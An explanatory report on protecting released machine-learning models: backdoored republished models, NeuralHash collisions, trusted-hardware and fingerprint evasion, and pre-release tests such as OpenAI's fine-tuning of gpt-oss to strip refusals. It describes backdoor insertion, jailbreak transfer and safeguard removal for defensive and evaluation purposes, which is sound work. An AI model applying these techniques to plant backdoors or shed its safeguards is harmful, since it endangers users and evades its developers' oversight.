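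Cong, Liu and Wu (2026), in *SW-ProxyCE*, attacked private models that read EEGs, recordings of the brain's electrical activity. The attacker has the public model from which the private one was derived and 20 labelled recordings of each class, and never queries the target. The attack averages the public model's descriptions of each class, then alters a recording in a single step that moves it away from its own class and towards the others.

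In the table's examples, the private model classified recordings from a person who was not in its training data. Accuracy is averaged over the classes, so guessing would give 50% for seizures, 33% for emotions and 25% for imagined movements.

| Task and public model | Only a new final layer trained | All parameters fine-tuned |
|---|---|---|
| Seizures, Neuro-GPT | 65.4% → 7.2% | 68.5% → 62.9% |
| Emotions, LaBraM | 53.9% → 33.4% | 55.4% → 47.7% |
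| Imagined movements, CBraMod | 45.4% → 13.5% | 53.7% → 46.8% |
| Imagined movements, MIRepNet | 49.7% → 5.6% | 58.3% → 9.7% |

For the three general-purpose public models, accuracy fell by an average of 31.8 percentage points across all tests with a new final layer and 14.0 with full fine-tuning. Models adapted from MIRepNet, which its developers built specifically for imagined movements, had hardly any protection with either method. In the table's examples, random noise of the same size lowered accuracy by less than half a point, except for LaBraM, where the drop was 4 to 8 points.

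These attackers had two advantages that a real one might lack. They knew the correct answer for every recording they altered, and their labelled examples came from the same collection as the private model's training data, though from a different part of it. When Cong and colleagues instead took the examples from one person in a different collection, the attack on imagined movements still lowered accuracy by 16.7 points on average. They also counted any wrong answer as a success. *Targeted Downstream-Agnostic Attack* (2026) describes a more demanding attacker, who wants every model built on a public one to give a particular wrong answer and counts any other error as a failure.

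Transfer can be much weaker in other settings. In *TRAP* (2026), which attacks robot-control models with printed or pasted image patches, an attack designed on a fine-tuned model succeeded 48% of the time on that model and 18% on its parent. Between two variants of another model, success fell from 33% to 9%. For language models, Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025) found in *One Leak Away* that prompts which defeat a released model's safeguards transfer better to its fine-tuned descendants than prompts from unrelated models do.

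An attacker who gets no feedback also can't tell which attempts will work. Arakelyan and colleagues cite earlier research that found it nearly impossible to predict whether an altered image would fool an unseen model. This uncertainty protects a clinic from an attacker who has one chance and fears being caught, but not from one who can upload a thousand images and needs only a few to succeed.

### NeuralHash

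In August 2021, Apple was planning to check photographs that users uploaded to iCloud for known images of child sexual abuse. A model called NeuralHash would turn each photograph into a short code, or hash, on the user's device, and the system would compare that hash with the hashes of the known images. Two versions of the same picture should have the same hash even if they differ in size.

*Learning to Break Deep Perceptual Hashing* (Struppek, Hintersdorf and colleagues, 2021) describes how the model hashes a photograph. A neural network with 1.8 million parameters condenses the photograph into 128 numbers. A fixed matrix then turns these into 96 numbers, and the hash records only whether each of the 96 is positive or negative.

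Apple had already put the model on its customers' devices in a disguised form. MacRumors' *Apple Says NeuralHash Tech Impacted by 'Hash Collisions' Is Not the Version* (2021) reports that a developer using the name Asuhariet Ygvar found it in iOS 14.3, rebuilt it and published the code. Gizmodo reported that within a couple of hours another researcher, whom OSnews names as Cory Cornelius, claimed a collision, meaning two different images with the same hash.

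Struppek and colleagues extracted the model from a Mac and showed that anyone who has it can produce collisions in bulk. They used the hashes of 20,580 photographs of dogs as a stand-in for the illegal images, and tried to alter 10,000 other photographs to match them. For each photograph, they picked the closest dog hash, then used gradients to push each of the 96 numbers to the required side of zero, with a penalty for visible changes. This succeeded for 90.8% of the photographs, after an average of about 1,200 steps. Some of the altered pictures had obvious patches of colour, but many looked almost the same as the originals. An attacker could send such pictures to someone to frame them.

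Apple told the news site Motherboard that the extracted version was generic and not the one it would use. It also said that nothing would happen until an account had 30 matches, after which a second, secret algorithm on Apple's servers would check the images, followed by a human reviewer. Matthew Green, a cryptographer at Johns Hopkins University, expected the final version to have collisions too, though he said Apple might change the hash function first. Nicholas Weaver, another researcher, thought attackers could only "annoy Apple's response team with garbage images", because they would also need the hashes of real illegal images and over 30 colliding pictures.

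Apple's reply is fairly convincing about attempts to frame users. An attacker could not interact with the second algorithm and could only hope that the collisions carried over, and a human reviewer would see that the pictures were harmless. The threshold of 30 adds less, because someone who can make one collision can make 30. MacRumors reports Apple's estimate that an account had a one in a trillion chance of being flagged by accident, but that figure does not cover deliberate collisions. The software company Roboflow also found two pairs of different images that had identical hashes by accident.

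The reply doesn't address people who want to hide illegal images. Struppek and colleagues also found that slight changes to a picture can stop it from matching its original hash. The later checks can't catch such a picture, because they run only after the first one has found enough matches. In *Apple's NeuralHash Algorithm Has Been Reverse-Engineered* (Schneier on Security, 2021), the security expert Bruce Schneier wrote that Apple never seemed to have considered attacks on the whole system, as opposed to its cryptography.

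### Altered copies with hidden triggers

A recipient can alter a model and republish it, which makes the people who download the altered copy possible victims. The alteration can be a backdoor, which makes the model behave normally until an input contains a trigger the attacker chose.

The best-known early example is BadNets, from 2017. The attacker adds the trigger to some of the training images, mislabels them and trains the model on them together with the untouched ones. A traffic-sign classifier trained this way can recognise ordinary stop signs correctly but read one with a particular sticker as a speed limit sign, so a test on ordinary signs wouldn't reveal the problem.

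This method requires training data and enough computing power to train the model, which few attackers have for the largest models. *Backdoor in Seconds* (Guo, Hu and colleagues, 2024) describes an attacker who needs neither. The attacker downloads a public image model and inserts a small lookup table after the layer that encodes the image. The table checks one position in each image for the trigger. If the trigger is there, the table replaces the model's description of the whole image with the description of an image from the class the attacker wants.

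The attacker then republishes the model and advertises it as an improvement. To make the claim plausible, the table also replaces the descriptions of some kinds of image that the original model handled badly with ones the model can classify. On a standard set of small photographs, the backdoor worked every time. Accuracy on ordinary images fell from 98.6% to 97.9% with one version of the trigger and didn't fall at all with another.

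The lookup table is an extra component, so a downloader who compares the model with the original could find it. Loading only the original parameters into the original architecture would leave it out. A backdoor trained into the parameters is harder to spot, because any fine-tuned model differs from its parent. Publishers can post a checksum, a short code computed from the files, which lets people detect a altered copy passed off as the original. It doesn't help them judge a modified version that is openly offered as an improvement. People who download language models without refusals have to take this risk, since the original publisher doesn't offer such a version.

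### A publisher who wants the fine-tuning data

A malicious publisher may also want to learn about the downloader's data. Suppose the hospital downloads a language model, fine-tunes it on patients' letters and lets other hospitals query the result. The usual threat model would treat the other hospitals as adversaries and the publisher as harmless. *PreCurious* (Liu, Cao and colleagues, 2024) treats the publisher as the adversary and describes the attack as a game.

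1. The adversary takes an honest model, trains it further on text similar to what the victim is likely to have, and publishes it with recommended settings for fine-tuning.
2. The victim fine-tunes it on private data, following those settings, and lets others query the result.
3. The adversary queries the fine-tuned model and guesses a secret, such as whether a given letter was in the data.

The adversary never sees the private data or interferes with the fine-tuning, but can submit any text and learn the model's loss on it. The victim may have chosen the altered model because of a mistyped name, or because someone broke into a legitimate model's page.

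The preparation affects how much the model memorises during fine-tuning. If the instructions are to stop after a fixed number of passes through the data, the adversary prepares a model that memorises quickly. If the instructions are to stop when performance no longer improves, the adversary prepares one that learns slowly, presumably so that the victim trains for longer. An audit of the downloaded model can't find any trace of the victim's letters, because the adversary has never seen them and the extra leakage appears only after fine-tuning.

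Liu and colleagues compared prepared versions of GPT-2 with the ordinary model, allowing the attack to wrongly flag only 0.01% of non-members. The share of members it identified was higher with the prepared versions, by a factor of 8 on a collection of company emails, 131 on medical abstracts and 36 on a standard collection of text. The underlying rates may be very low. If the attack on the ordinary model caught just 0.01% of members, as guessing would, 131 times that would be 1.3%. Even then, if a tenth of the candidates were members, about 94% of those flagged would have been in the data.

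Adding noise during fine-tuning made membership inference less successful. But even with a very strict ε of 0.05, Liu and colleagues extracted three email addresses from a model fine-tuned from their prepared version, and none from one fine-tuned from the honest version. This is consistent with the guarantee of differential privacy, which holds whatever else the adversary knows but covers only one record at a time. It doesn't hide what other records or sources reveal. An address can appear in many emails, and the adversary in this test also had a redacted copy of the same collection, which provided the context around each missing address.

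The guarantee holds for any starting parameters that don't depend on the private data, so it covers a model that an attacker has prepared. A hospital that fine-tunes someone else's model on patients' letters should therefore add noise, count all of a patient's letters as one record, and choose its own training settings. It should also avoid publishing a redacted version of the letters, and return only text to anyone who queries the model, because this attack relies on knowing the loss.

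## Keeping parameters from clients who run the model themselves

A hospital may want its partner clinics to run the tuberculosis classifier on their own machines, so that they can use it offline and without sharing their patients' data. It may also want to stop them from reading the parameters. If it could do both, a clinic would hold the files but have only black-box access. Publishers have tried to achieve this with disguised files, special hardware and cryptography.

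### Models inside apps

The easiest method is to encrypt the model file and have the app decrypt it at run time. But the app must carry or fetch the key, and the decrypted parameters then sit in the phone's memory. Since the adversary owns the phone, the publisher is trusting the client not to read them.

Many developers don't encrypt the model file. Sun, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Mind Your Weight(s)*, searched 46,753 Android apps from American and Chinese app stores and found 1,468 that ran a model on the phone. In 602 of these (41%), anyone could copy the model straight from the installation package. Of the apps that did protect their models, the researchers ran 29 on their own phone and extracted 18 models by searching its memory. That would be a success rate of 62%, though they report 66%. Because many developers use the same suppliers, those 18 models turned up in 347 apps. Some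 developers had encrypted their models several times, which didn't help because the app still had to decrypt them before use.

Those figures are six years old. *NeuroDeX* (2025) cites a later tool that extracted models from apps and got 82.73% of them to run. Huang, Zheng and colleagues (2026), in *Attack and Defense Landscape of Mobile On-device AI Systems*, still call theft "far from trivial", because some developers write their own encryption and model software. A thief may have to start over with each such app. Phone software usually leaves out the code for computing gradients, but Huang and colleagues describe tools that convert an extracted model into one that can compute them.

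### Clients who can't look inside

*SODA* (Atrey, Sinha and colleagues, 2023) assumes that the client can't inspect the memory of a running program. It studies clients who only query an app on their own phone, for example to find out which inputs would earn them the best credit-card offer. Hiding the model made little difference. With random queries, finding as many of a neural network's possible answers as they could took 0.09 seconds when the model was open and 18 seconds when it was hidden. The extra time came from not knowing which inputs the model used. *SODA* therefore adds a detector that looks for suspicious patterns of queries. If the detector runs on the client's phone, it depends on the same assumption, because a client who can alter the app can switch it off.

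This assumption is reasonable for an ordinary customer who wants a slightly better offer, but not for a competitor, who can install the app on a phone set up to read memory. Huang and colleagues consider such attacks practical on the attacker's own device and harder on someone else's.

Juuti and colleagues, who designed the PRADA detector, make the stronger assumption that a model isolated on a client's device is as well protected as one on a server, and that physical access doesn't help the client. They expect special hardware to provide this isolation, so the assumption depends on how well the hardware works.

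### Trusted execution environments

The hardware they have in mind is a trusted execution environment (TEE), a protected area whose contents the computer's owner is not supposed to be able to read. *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) lists three things a TEE should do: encrypt its memory with keys that the operating system never has, detect tampering with that memory, and sign a statement of which software it has loaded (attestation).

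To use a TEE, the hospital would send each clinic an encrypted classifier. The clinic's chip would use a private key built in by its manufacturer to prove that it was genuine and had loaded the hospital's program. The hospital would send the decryption key into the protected area only after checking this proof. NVIDIA's *Hardware-Rooted AI Security That Won't Slow You Down* describes this procedure for NVIDIA chips and adds that the check usually happens only once, at startup. The hospital has to trust its own program and the chip's manufacturer, while the clinic controls the rest of the machine.

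Even a perfect TEE leaves the clinic with black-box access. If the hospital's program returned probabilities, the clinic could work out the toy classifier's parameters from three answers. The program should therefore return only labels. It could also stop after a fixed number of queries, as long as the clinic couldn't reset the counter.

### Why large models get only partial protection

The tuberculosis classifier would fit easily into a TEE, but a language model often won't. *Vulnerabilities in Partial TEE-Shielded LLM Inference with Precomputed Noise* (Saini, Jiang and Liu, 2026) gives the capacity of ARM TrustZone, a common TEE on phones, as 16 to 64 megabytes. A single matrix in one layer of the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 takes up 112 megabytes. Server TEEs can hold far more, but their processors are slow at matrix arithmetic compared with a graphics processor (GPU), which often lies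 outside the protected area.

Some designers therefore protected only the most sensitive layers and left the other parameters readable. Newer schemes scramble the parameters and store them outside the TEE, keeping the key inside. If the publisher started from a public model, an attacker may be able to undo light scrambling by comparing the scrambled parameters with the public ones, as in an attack that Huang and colleagues describe.

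Most of these schemes also hide the numbers that pass between the TEE and the GPU. Let a be the list of numbers going into a layer, and W the matrix that the layer multiplies them by. Apart from the scrambling, the computation has three steps.

1. The TEE adds a list of secret random numbers, m, to a, and sends a + m to the GPU.
2. The GPU multiplies this by W and returns (a + m)W.
3. The TEE subtracts mW, which leaves aW.

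The third step is the difficult one, because computing mW for fresh noise takes as much arithmetic as the multiplication the TEE was meant to avoid. When Saini and colleagues tried it with the 8-billion-parameter model, the first token of an answer took 187 seconds. A shortcut reduced this to 3.61 seconds. The TEE prepares a few noise lists in advance (ten, for example), along with their products with W, and then mixes the lists in random proportions to make the noise for each computation.

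### How the shortcut fails

Saini and colleagues showed that an attacker can exploit this shortcut to recover the parameters. They assume the TEE itself is perfectly secure. The attacker controls the operating system, the memory and the GPU, can read and change everything that passes between the TEE and the GPU, and knows how the scheme works but not its keys. This fairly describes a technically skilled client running the model on its own machine.

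If there were only one prepared list, the noise would always be a multiple of it, and an attacker who had seen the noise once could remove it from everything that followed. With ten lists, the attacker needs slightly more than ten observations. After removing the noise, the attacker can work out how the TEE rearranges the numbers and use that to unscramble the parameters.

Recovering the secrets of one layer took about 6 minutes for the 8-billion-parameter model and 101 minutes for a 405-billion-parameter Llama model. If each of the smaller model's 32 layers took the same time, recovering the whole model would take just over three hours. The recovered model had the same accuracy as the original on a mathematics test. It produced 240 tokens per second, compared with 18 for the protected version that paying customers would use.

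Preparing more noise lists lengthens the attack proportionally but doesn't prevent it. Saini and colleagues also defeated a related check, in which the TEE mixes in computations with known answers to detect false results from the GPU. They ran these attacks on their own simulations of the schemes, not on commercial products. Some of the schemes they discuss don't specify the shortcut, but Saini and colleagues argue that such schemes would need it to run large models at a useful speed.

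### Confidential computing on GPUs

Newer data-centre chips can avoid this compromise by extending the protected area to the GPU. According to *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), NVIDIA's H100 encrypts data travelling between the main processor and the GPU, but not the GPU's memory or the direct links between GPUs. Its successor, the B100, encrypts both.

The protection no longer has to slow a model much. On a machine with eight B200 GPUs, Asad and Grunseid found that it slowed well-configured language models by about 1% to 3%, though the slowdown could be 30% to 40% with standard software. Training on all eight GPUs slowed by 10% to 13%. NVIDIA reports slowdowns of 1.0% to 7.5% when running a large model on the B300. Both sources may have an interest in favorable results, since NVIDIA sells the chips and Asad and Grunseid work for Confidential.ai. Neither tested whether the protection works.

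Outsiders find NVIDIA's system hard to test. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) describes it as proprietary, highly complex and difficult to inspect. The system also relies on a trusted execution environment (TEE) in the server's main processor, and researchers have recently broken several TEEs of this kind.

| Attack | What the attacker needs | What the researchers achieved |
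|---|---|---|
| TEE.fail (October 2025) | Equipment that listens to the connection between processor and memory | Extracted the keys that Intel chips use for attestation |
| Fabricked (April 2026) | Control of an AMD server's firmware, without physical access | Read and changed protected memory, and forged attestation |
| DDRop (September 2026) | Control of the server's software, and brief access to insert a circuit board costing under $200 | Read protected memory on an Intel server and falsified the record of which software had started |

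The keys from TEE.fail let the researchers run GPU computations outside the protected area and still pass NVIDIA's attestation check. A client who did this would receive the publisher's decryption key on an unprotected machine.

DDRop exploits a gap in the memory encryption. The processor can check that data is properly encrypted but not that it is the latest version, according to The Hacker News' *New DDRop Attack Breaks Intel TDX and AMD SEV-SNP Confidential Computing* (2026). The inserted board blocks chosen updates, so the processor accepts the old data as current. A client might be able to use this to stop a query counter from advancing.

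Fabricked is easier to fix than physical attacks such as TEE.fail. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with 'Fabricked'* reports that AMD's advisory lists firmware updates. AMD wrote in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025), its response to TEE.fail, that it planned no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its technology. Intel takes the same position in *TEE.fail* (2025).

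That position makes some sense for cloud computing, where the customer mainly fears the provider's software and staff, and guards keep strangers away from the machines. It is much less reassuring for a publisher whose adversary owns the server and can open it. A clinic is unlikely to open its server to get the parameters of a tuberculosis classifier, but a competitor might do so for a leading language model.

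The publisher could instead require clients to run the model in a data centre they don't control. A client would then need an accomplice there to insert a circuit board. The publisher must also be sure it is sending its key to the right machine. SC Media's *Confidential computing's remote attestation protocol may have fundamental flaw* (2026) reports that attackers can divert connections protected by attestation to a compromised machine, because attestation covers a server's software but not its location. Researchers tried seven ways of tying the attestation to the connection, and none prevented this.

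### Computing with encrypted parameters

Homomorphic encryption lets a computer do arithmetic on encrypted numbers without decrypting them, so the publisher doesn't have to trust a chip manufacturer. Usually the client encrypts its input and the publisher's server does the computation, which protects the client's data while the parameters stay on the server. For a client to do the computation instead, such as a clinic running a hospital's model, the publisher would encrypt the parameters.

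Write E(w) for the encrypted form of w. Some schemes let anyone add encrypted numbers together and multiply them by ordinary ones. For the patient with measurements 2 and 1, the clinic could then compute

2 × E(w₁) + 1 × E(w₂) + E(b) = E(2w₁ + w₂ + b) = E(0.5)

The clinic can't decrypt the answer itself, because the same key would decrypt the parameters. It has to send the result to the hospital, which decrypts it and returns 0.5. The clinic therefore depends on the hospital for every answer, even though it runs the model itself. A dishonest clinic could also send E(w₁), disguised by adding an encrypted zero, and get back w₁. To prevent this, the hospital would have to require proof that each number came from a proper forward pass, which adds computation.

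Neural networks already run slowly on encrypted data. *CryptoNets* (Gilad-Bachrach and colleagues, 2016) used a small network to classify about 59,000 encrypted images of handwritten digits an hour. But it processed them in batches of 4,096 that took about four minutes each, so a client with a single image also had to wait about four minutes. Methods have since improved, but according to Saini and colleagues, homomorphic encryption is still often too slow for language models that must answer quickly.

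### The limit on obfuscation

The clinic could work alone if the hospital gave it a program that contained the decryption key but used it only to decrypt final answers. The hospital would have to hide the key inside a program the clinic can read. A strong form of obfuscation would rewrite a program so that it still works but reveals nothing beyond its answers. In *On the (Im)possibility of Obfuscating Programs* (2001), Barak and colleagues proved that no method can do this for every program.

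Their proof uses programs designed to be impossible to hide. One such program contains two long secret numbers, α and β, and has two modes. In the first mode, it returns β if the input is α, and 0 otherwise. In the second mode, it takes another program as input, runs that program on α, and returns 1 if the result is β, and 0 otherwise. Someone who can only send queries has practically no chance of guessing α or of writing a program that passes the test, so they see only zeros. Someone who has a copy can feed it to itself and get a 1, however thoroughly the publisher has scrambled it, and so learns something that queries could not reveal.

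The problem remains even if the method is restricted to neural networks, because networks can imitate logic circuits. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, Barak and colleagues also extended their result to very simple circuits that are essentially shallow neural networks. A publisher should therefore disbelieve any product that claims to hide the parameters of every network perfectly.

The theorem doesn't show that a particular language model or X-ray classifier is impossible to hide, because nobody has established that such models share the peculiar structure of the programs in the proof. The theorem also doesn't rule out weaker aims, such as making extraction slow and expensive. Another, indistinguishability obfuscation, requires only that two programs of the same size and with the same behaviour look alike after scrambling. Cryptographers have found ways to achieve it in theory,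 but these methods are far too slow for a practical neural network.

Some models meet the strong definition without any obfuscation. Three queries are enough to recover the toy classifier's parameters, so the hospital could publish them without revealing more than the answers already do. Even a perfectly obfuscated model would allow membership inference if it returned probabilities.

### A different fingerprint in every copy

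If a publisher can't hide the parameters, fingerprints can still help it trace a leak. They require few resources and no trust in the client's hardware. They deter recipients from sharing a copy but don't prevent it, and Mistral's model leaked despite its watermark.

Suppose the hospital has a larger network and chooses 1,000 of its parameters. In each clinic's copy, it raises or lowers each of these slightly, in a random pattern unique to that clinic. If a copy appears online, the hospital subtracts the original parameters from the copy's and checks which clinic's pattern matches the differences. A single clinic can't tell which parameters were changed.

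Two clinics can find many of the marks by comparing their copies. Their patterns differ in about 500 places, and they can erase those marks by setting each parameter halfway between its two values. The copies agree on the other 500 marks, so those remain. They all match both clinics' patterns, while an innocent clinic's pattern would match only about half of them, so the hospital can still identify the culprits. Each additional colluder halves the number of surviving marks. With ten clinics, only about two of the 1,000 would be left, too few to identify anyone.

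With better patterns, the number of marks needs to grow only with the square of the number of colluders, as Gábor Tardos showed in *Optimal Probabilistic Fingerprint Codes* (2003). His result assumes that colluders can't change a mark where all their copies agree. That assumption is poor for neural networks, because fine-tuning can change every parameter at once. A thief can also reorder the hidden units without affecting the output, and the hospital would then have to restore the original order before it could look for a pattern.

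The hospital could instead train each copy to give unusual answers to certain secret questions. It could then recognise a stolen model even if the thief only let people send it queries. In *Scalable Fingerprinting of Large Language Models* (2025), Nasery and colleagues put 24,576 of these question-and-answer pairs into an 8-billion-parameter Llama model without making it less capable. They reported that the fingerprints persisted after fine-tuning on standard data.

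Using many pairs helps against collusion. Colluders can ask all their copies each question and withhold the answer if the answers differ, so only the pairs that all their copies share remain detectable. If the hospital gives each clinic a random half of 24,000 pairs, five colluders will share about 750 and ten will share about 23. The chance that a given innocent clinic also has all 23 is about one in eight million. Fifteen colluders will probably share one pair or none.

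These calculations assume that the thief doesn't try to remove the fingerprints. In *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (2025), Nasery and other colleagues designed attacks that a malicious client hosting a stolen model could use. The attacks completely evaded ten recent fingerprinting schemes while keeping the model useful. Fingerprints are therefore more likely to catch an employee who shares a model on impulse than a thief who expects the publisher to check for fingerprints.

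## Choosing the attacker to test against before release

A publisher planning an open release can't reliably hide the model's parameters or recall them later, so it has to find out beforehand what a hostile recipient could do with them. Differential privacy provably protects the people in the training data against every computation, but nobody has a similar proof against misuse, so the publisher has to rely on tests. Since no test can try every computation, the publisher must choose an attacker with limited resources, spend a few weeks or months attacking the model as that attacker would, and then decide whether to release it.

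### What the attacker can spend

A claim that a model resists tampering needs to state the attacker's budget, including resources other than money. The table describes two attackers a publisher might choose to test against.

| Resource | A clinic attacking the tuberculosis classifier | A gang adapting a language model for cyberattacks |
|---|---|---|
| Money | $200 of computing | $1 million of computing |
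| Skill | One employee who knows some statistics | A team that has fine-tuned language models before |
| Data | The clinic's own patient records | Practice exercises and records of past break-ins |
| Tools | Published attack code | Training software, a web browser and hacking programs |
| Time | A few evenings | Six months |
| Later techniques | Whatever appears during the patients' lifetimes | Whatever appears while the model is still useful |

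Computing is the easiest of these to price. At $3 an hour per processor, $1 million rents a thousand processors for two weeks.

A larger testing budget helps only if money is what limits the attacker. Removing a model's refusals is so cheap that a million-dollar test would find little that a hundred-dollar test would miss. Restoring filtered knowledge depends on rare documents, which extra processors can't replace. The publisher should work out which resource an attacker would run out of first and give its testers plenty of it.

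Beginners can download a model that an expert has altered, so a test should let experts alter the model and then measure how much the altered version would help a beginner.

Time matters because recipients can keep the version they downloaded while attacks improve. Suppose the cost of achieving a given result halves every h years. In t years, an attacker with b dollars can then do what today would cost

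b × 2^(t/h)

If h is 1 and the publisher wants the model to stay safe for five years, it should spend $320,000 on testing to simulate an attacker with $10,000 at the end of that period. Nobody knows h in advance, and the formula accounts only for existing attacks becoming cheaper. Testers can't use techniques that nobody has invented yet, so the publisher should also leave a margin between the test results and the level it considers dangerous.

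RAND, an American research institute, sorts attackers who try to steal weights from a company's servers into five tiers, from amateurs to the best-funded operations of leading states. For an open model, the tiers matter only until release, because after that even an amateur can download the weights.

The US government's guidance is still a draft. NIST's *Managing Misuse Risk for Dual-Use Foundation Models* (2025) is the second version of voluntary guidelines for developers, and it adds an appendix on how to evaluate models. NIST stopped taking comments on it in March 2025, according to Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk*. Because the guidelines are voluntary, a model's publisher still decides which attacker to test against.

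### OpenAI's attack on its own model

In August 2025, OpenAI released two open-weight language models, together named gpt-oss. Publishers of earlier open models had often estimated possible harm by reporting the rate at which the released version refused unsafe requests. Wallace, Watkins and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs*, point out that a determined attacker wouldn't use the released version unchanged. They therefore fine-tuned a near-final copy of the larger model to be as dangerous as they could make it in biology and cybersecurity.

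"Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs" assumes an attacker who knows machine learning well, has good training software, can collect specialist data, and can spend at least $1 million on computing. It also assumes the attacker cannot train a model as good as gpt-oss from scratch. This is a sensible upper limit, because someone who could build an equivalent model would gain little from the release.

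The team used reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and training strengthens whatever led to success. They first rewarded the model for complying with unsafe requests, which brought its refusals close to zero without making it less capable. For biology, they also trained it on specialist questions and taught it to use a web browser better. For cybersecurity, they trained it on 264 "capture-the-flag" challenges, in which the player breaks into a deliberately vulnerable system to find hidden text.

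OpenAI rates a model "High" in biology if it could give beginners meaningful help in creating known biological threats. OpenAI had already judged its closed model o3 to be below that level, so it used o3 for comparison.

| Tests | Altered gpt-oss compared with o3 | Compared with other open models |
|---|---|---|
| Biology, OpenAI's tests | One point better on one test, worse on the others | Generally the most capable, but on some tests by little or nothing |
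| Biology, tests by the non-profit SecureBio | About the same on average | About 3 to 5 points better than DeepSeek R1 with a browser |
| Cybersecurity | No better on any test | Not compared |

Most of the improvement in biology came from removing refusals and adding the browser. An attacker could probably do both for much less than $1 million, so the results are also informative about poorer attackers.

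In cybersecurity, fine-tuning made hardly any difference. The model mostly failed because it managed its time badly, misused its tools or gave up on promising approaches. In simulated computer networks, neither gpt-oss nor o3 completed any attack without hints. Wallace and colleagues estimated that the model would need 367 attempts per challenge to solve 75% of the professional-level challenges. An attacker using a private computer to search public code for flaws might be able to make that many attempts, but someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system probably couldn't.

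The study also helps explain why OpenAI's filtering of its training data had so little effect. OpenAI had cut several biology datasets by about half, yet gpt-oss did about as well on biology tests as o4-mini, a closed model of similar general ability whose data OpenAI had not cut in this way. A model can probably learn much the same biology from half the documents. The filters in *Deep Ignorance*, by contrast, removed nearly everything on their subject.

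According to OpenAI's *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025), the company's Safety Advisory Group reviewed the tests and concluded that even the altered model did not reach High in either field. Another open model already scored at or near gpt-oss's level on most of the biology tests. Wallace and colleagues write that their results contributed to the decision to release.

### Objections to the gpt-oss test

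OpenAI wanted to release the model, and it also chose the attacker, carried out the attack and judged the result, though it asked outsiders for advice and had SecureBio run some of the tests. It published its methods only in outline and kept the altered models private. This is reasonable given what the models were for, but it makes the study hard to repeat. Other researchers can at least attack the public weights in their own way.

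The attack may also have been too weak, as Wallace and colleagues admit. Their training data were limited and included no examples of real, previously unknown software flaws. Their tools were simple, and other researchers have had better results with more elaborate ones. They also didn't further pretrain the model on the documents that had been filtered out, as a real attacker might. Most of their tests used harmless tasks as stand-ins for dangerous ones.

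OpenAI compared a version of gpt-oss fine-tuned for harm with other open models that it had not fine-tuned this way. This probably made the release look riskier than it was, since a rival that scores as well without such training could score higher with it.

The comparison with o3 might understate the risk of releasing gpt-oss. For biology, Wallace and colleagues used a version of o3 that doesn't refuse, to stand in for what an attacker might get by tricking the public version. But OpenAI can monitor o3's use, close accounts and withdraw the model, so an altered gpt-oss of equal ability would be more useful to a criminal. The comparison is therefore better evidence that gpt-oss fell short of OpenAI's High capability threshold than that criminals already had an equally useful model.

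### Thinking Machines and Inkling

Thinking Machines, an American AI company, released an open model called Inkling on 15 July 2026. According to the *Inkling Model Card* (2026), it has 975 billion parameters, and a version with rounded parameters runs on eight H200 processors. At $3 an hour each, renting those would cost $24 an hour, so a private person with a short task could afford to run even a model of this size.

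In *A Safe Path to Open Weights* (2026), Thinking Machines bases release decisions on two questions. It first asks whether the model is safe, including after someone removes its safeguards. It then asks whether the "ecosystem" is ready, which mainly means whether other organisations can detect attacks and fix their weaknesses in time.

To answer the first question, the company ran its own tests, gave four outside organisations early access, and fine-tuned the model to find its worst-case abilities. Among the four, FAR.AI tested for dangerous knowledge of weapons and hacking, and Apollo Research looked for scheming and sabotage. The company also considered whether Inkling might make existing dangers easier to exploit, since it accepts images and sound and is easy to customise. It concluded that the release was unlikely to add material risk beyond that of existing open models. The model card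 mentions variants with suppressed refusals, but unlike OpenAI's study it doesn't state the attacker's budget, so a reader can't tell how hard the company tried.

The second question is useful to add because the same model does less harm in a world that has prepared for it. The company suggests preparing by widening access in stages. A few users would query the model on a server first, then the public would, and the publisher would release the weights only if the evidence supported it. A fine-tuning service, such as the company's own Tinker, could come between server queries and open weights. Until the weights are released, the publisher can watch how people use the model and cut off their access, and defenders have time to find and fix the flaws that the model exposes.

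Inkling did not go through these stages. Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) reports that its full weights were available the day it was announced. The company did plan to test a smaller version before releasing that version's weights. The description of staged release came two weeks later, as a plan for models in general. The company justified releasing Inkling's weights on the grounds that it was less capable than the leading models.

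Thinking Machines acknowledges it hasn't settled how to measure readiness or what evidence should move a model to the next stage. It promises a more detailed framework with conditions for stopping. Until a publisher says what would count as an unready world, the question of whether the world is ready can't block a release.

### Matching the evaluator's access to the client's

How much outside testers can discover depends on their access. Let E be the set of attacks an evaluator can try and R the set a client will be able to try. If every attack in E is also in R, then

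greatest harm over E ≤ greatest harm over R

An evaluator who can only send queries to a future open model therefore finds a lower limit on the harm it could do. A bad result is still informative. According to CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight*, the security company Mindgard needed only a week and some misleading instructions to make the open model Kimi K2.6 produce dangerous information about weapons and terrorism. But a failed attempt would have shown little about what people could do by fine-tuning the model.

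Evaluators therefore need at least the access that clients will have. The table applies this rule to the forms of release, using the tests that *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Kolt and colleagues, 2024) lists for each kind of access.

| Planned release | Least access for evaluators | Tests this allows |
|---|---|---|
| Query service, text only | Black-box | Test questions, hand-written attacks, attacks developed on other models |
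| Query service with probabilities | Grey-box | The same, and attacks guided by those probabilities |
| Fine-tuning service | Grey-box, with fine-tuning | The same, and fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data |
| Download | White-box | All of these, attacks that use gradients or internal states, and fine-tuning by any method |

Casper and colleagues recommend white-box audits even for models that will stay on a server, because such audits find problems more efficiently. Evaluators usually have weeks, while attackers have as long as people use the model, and better access can partly make up for the difference. Casper and colleagues also want evaluators to see the publisher's code, training data and internal test results, which most recipients of a model never get. Setting up a fine-tuning run from scratch can take weeks or months, and the publisher's code can save much of that time.

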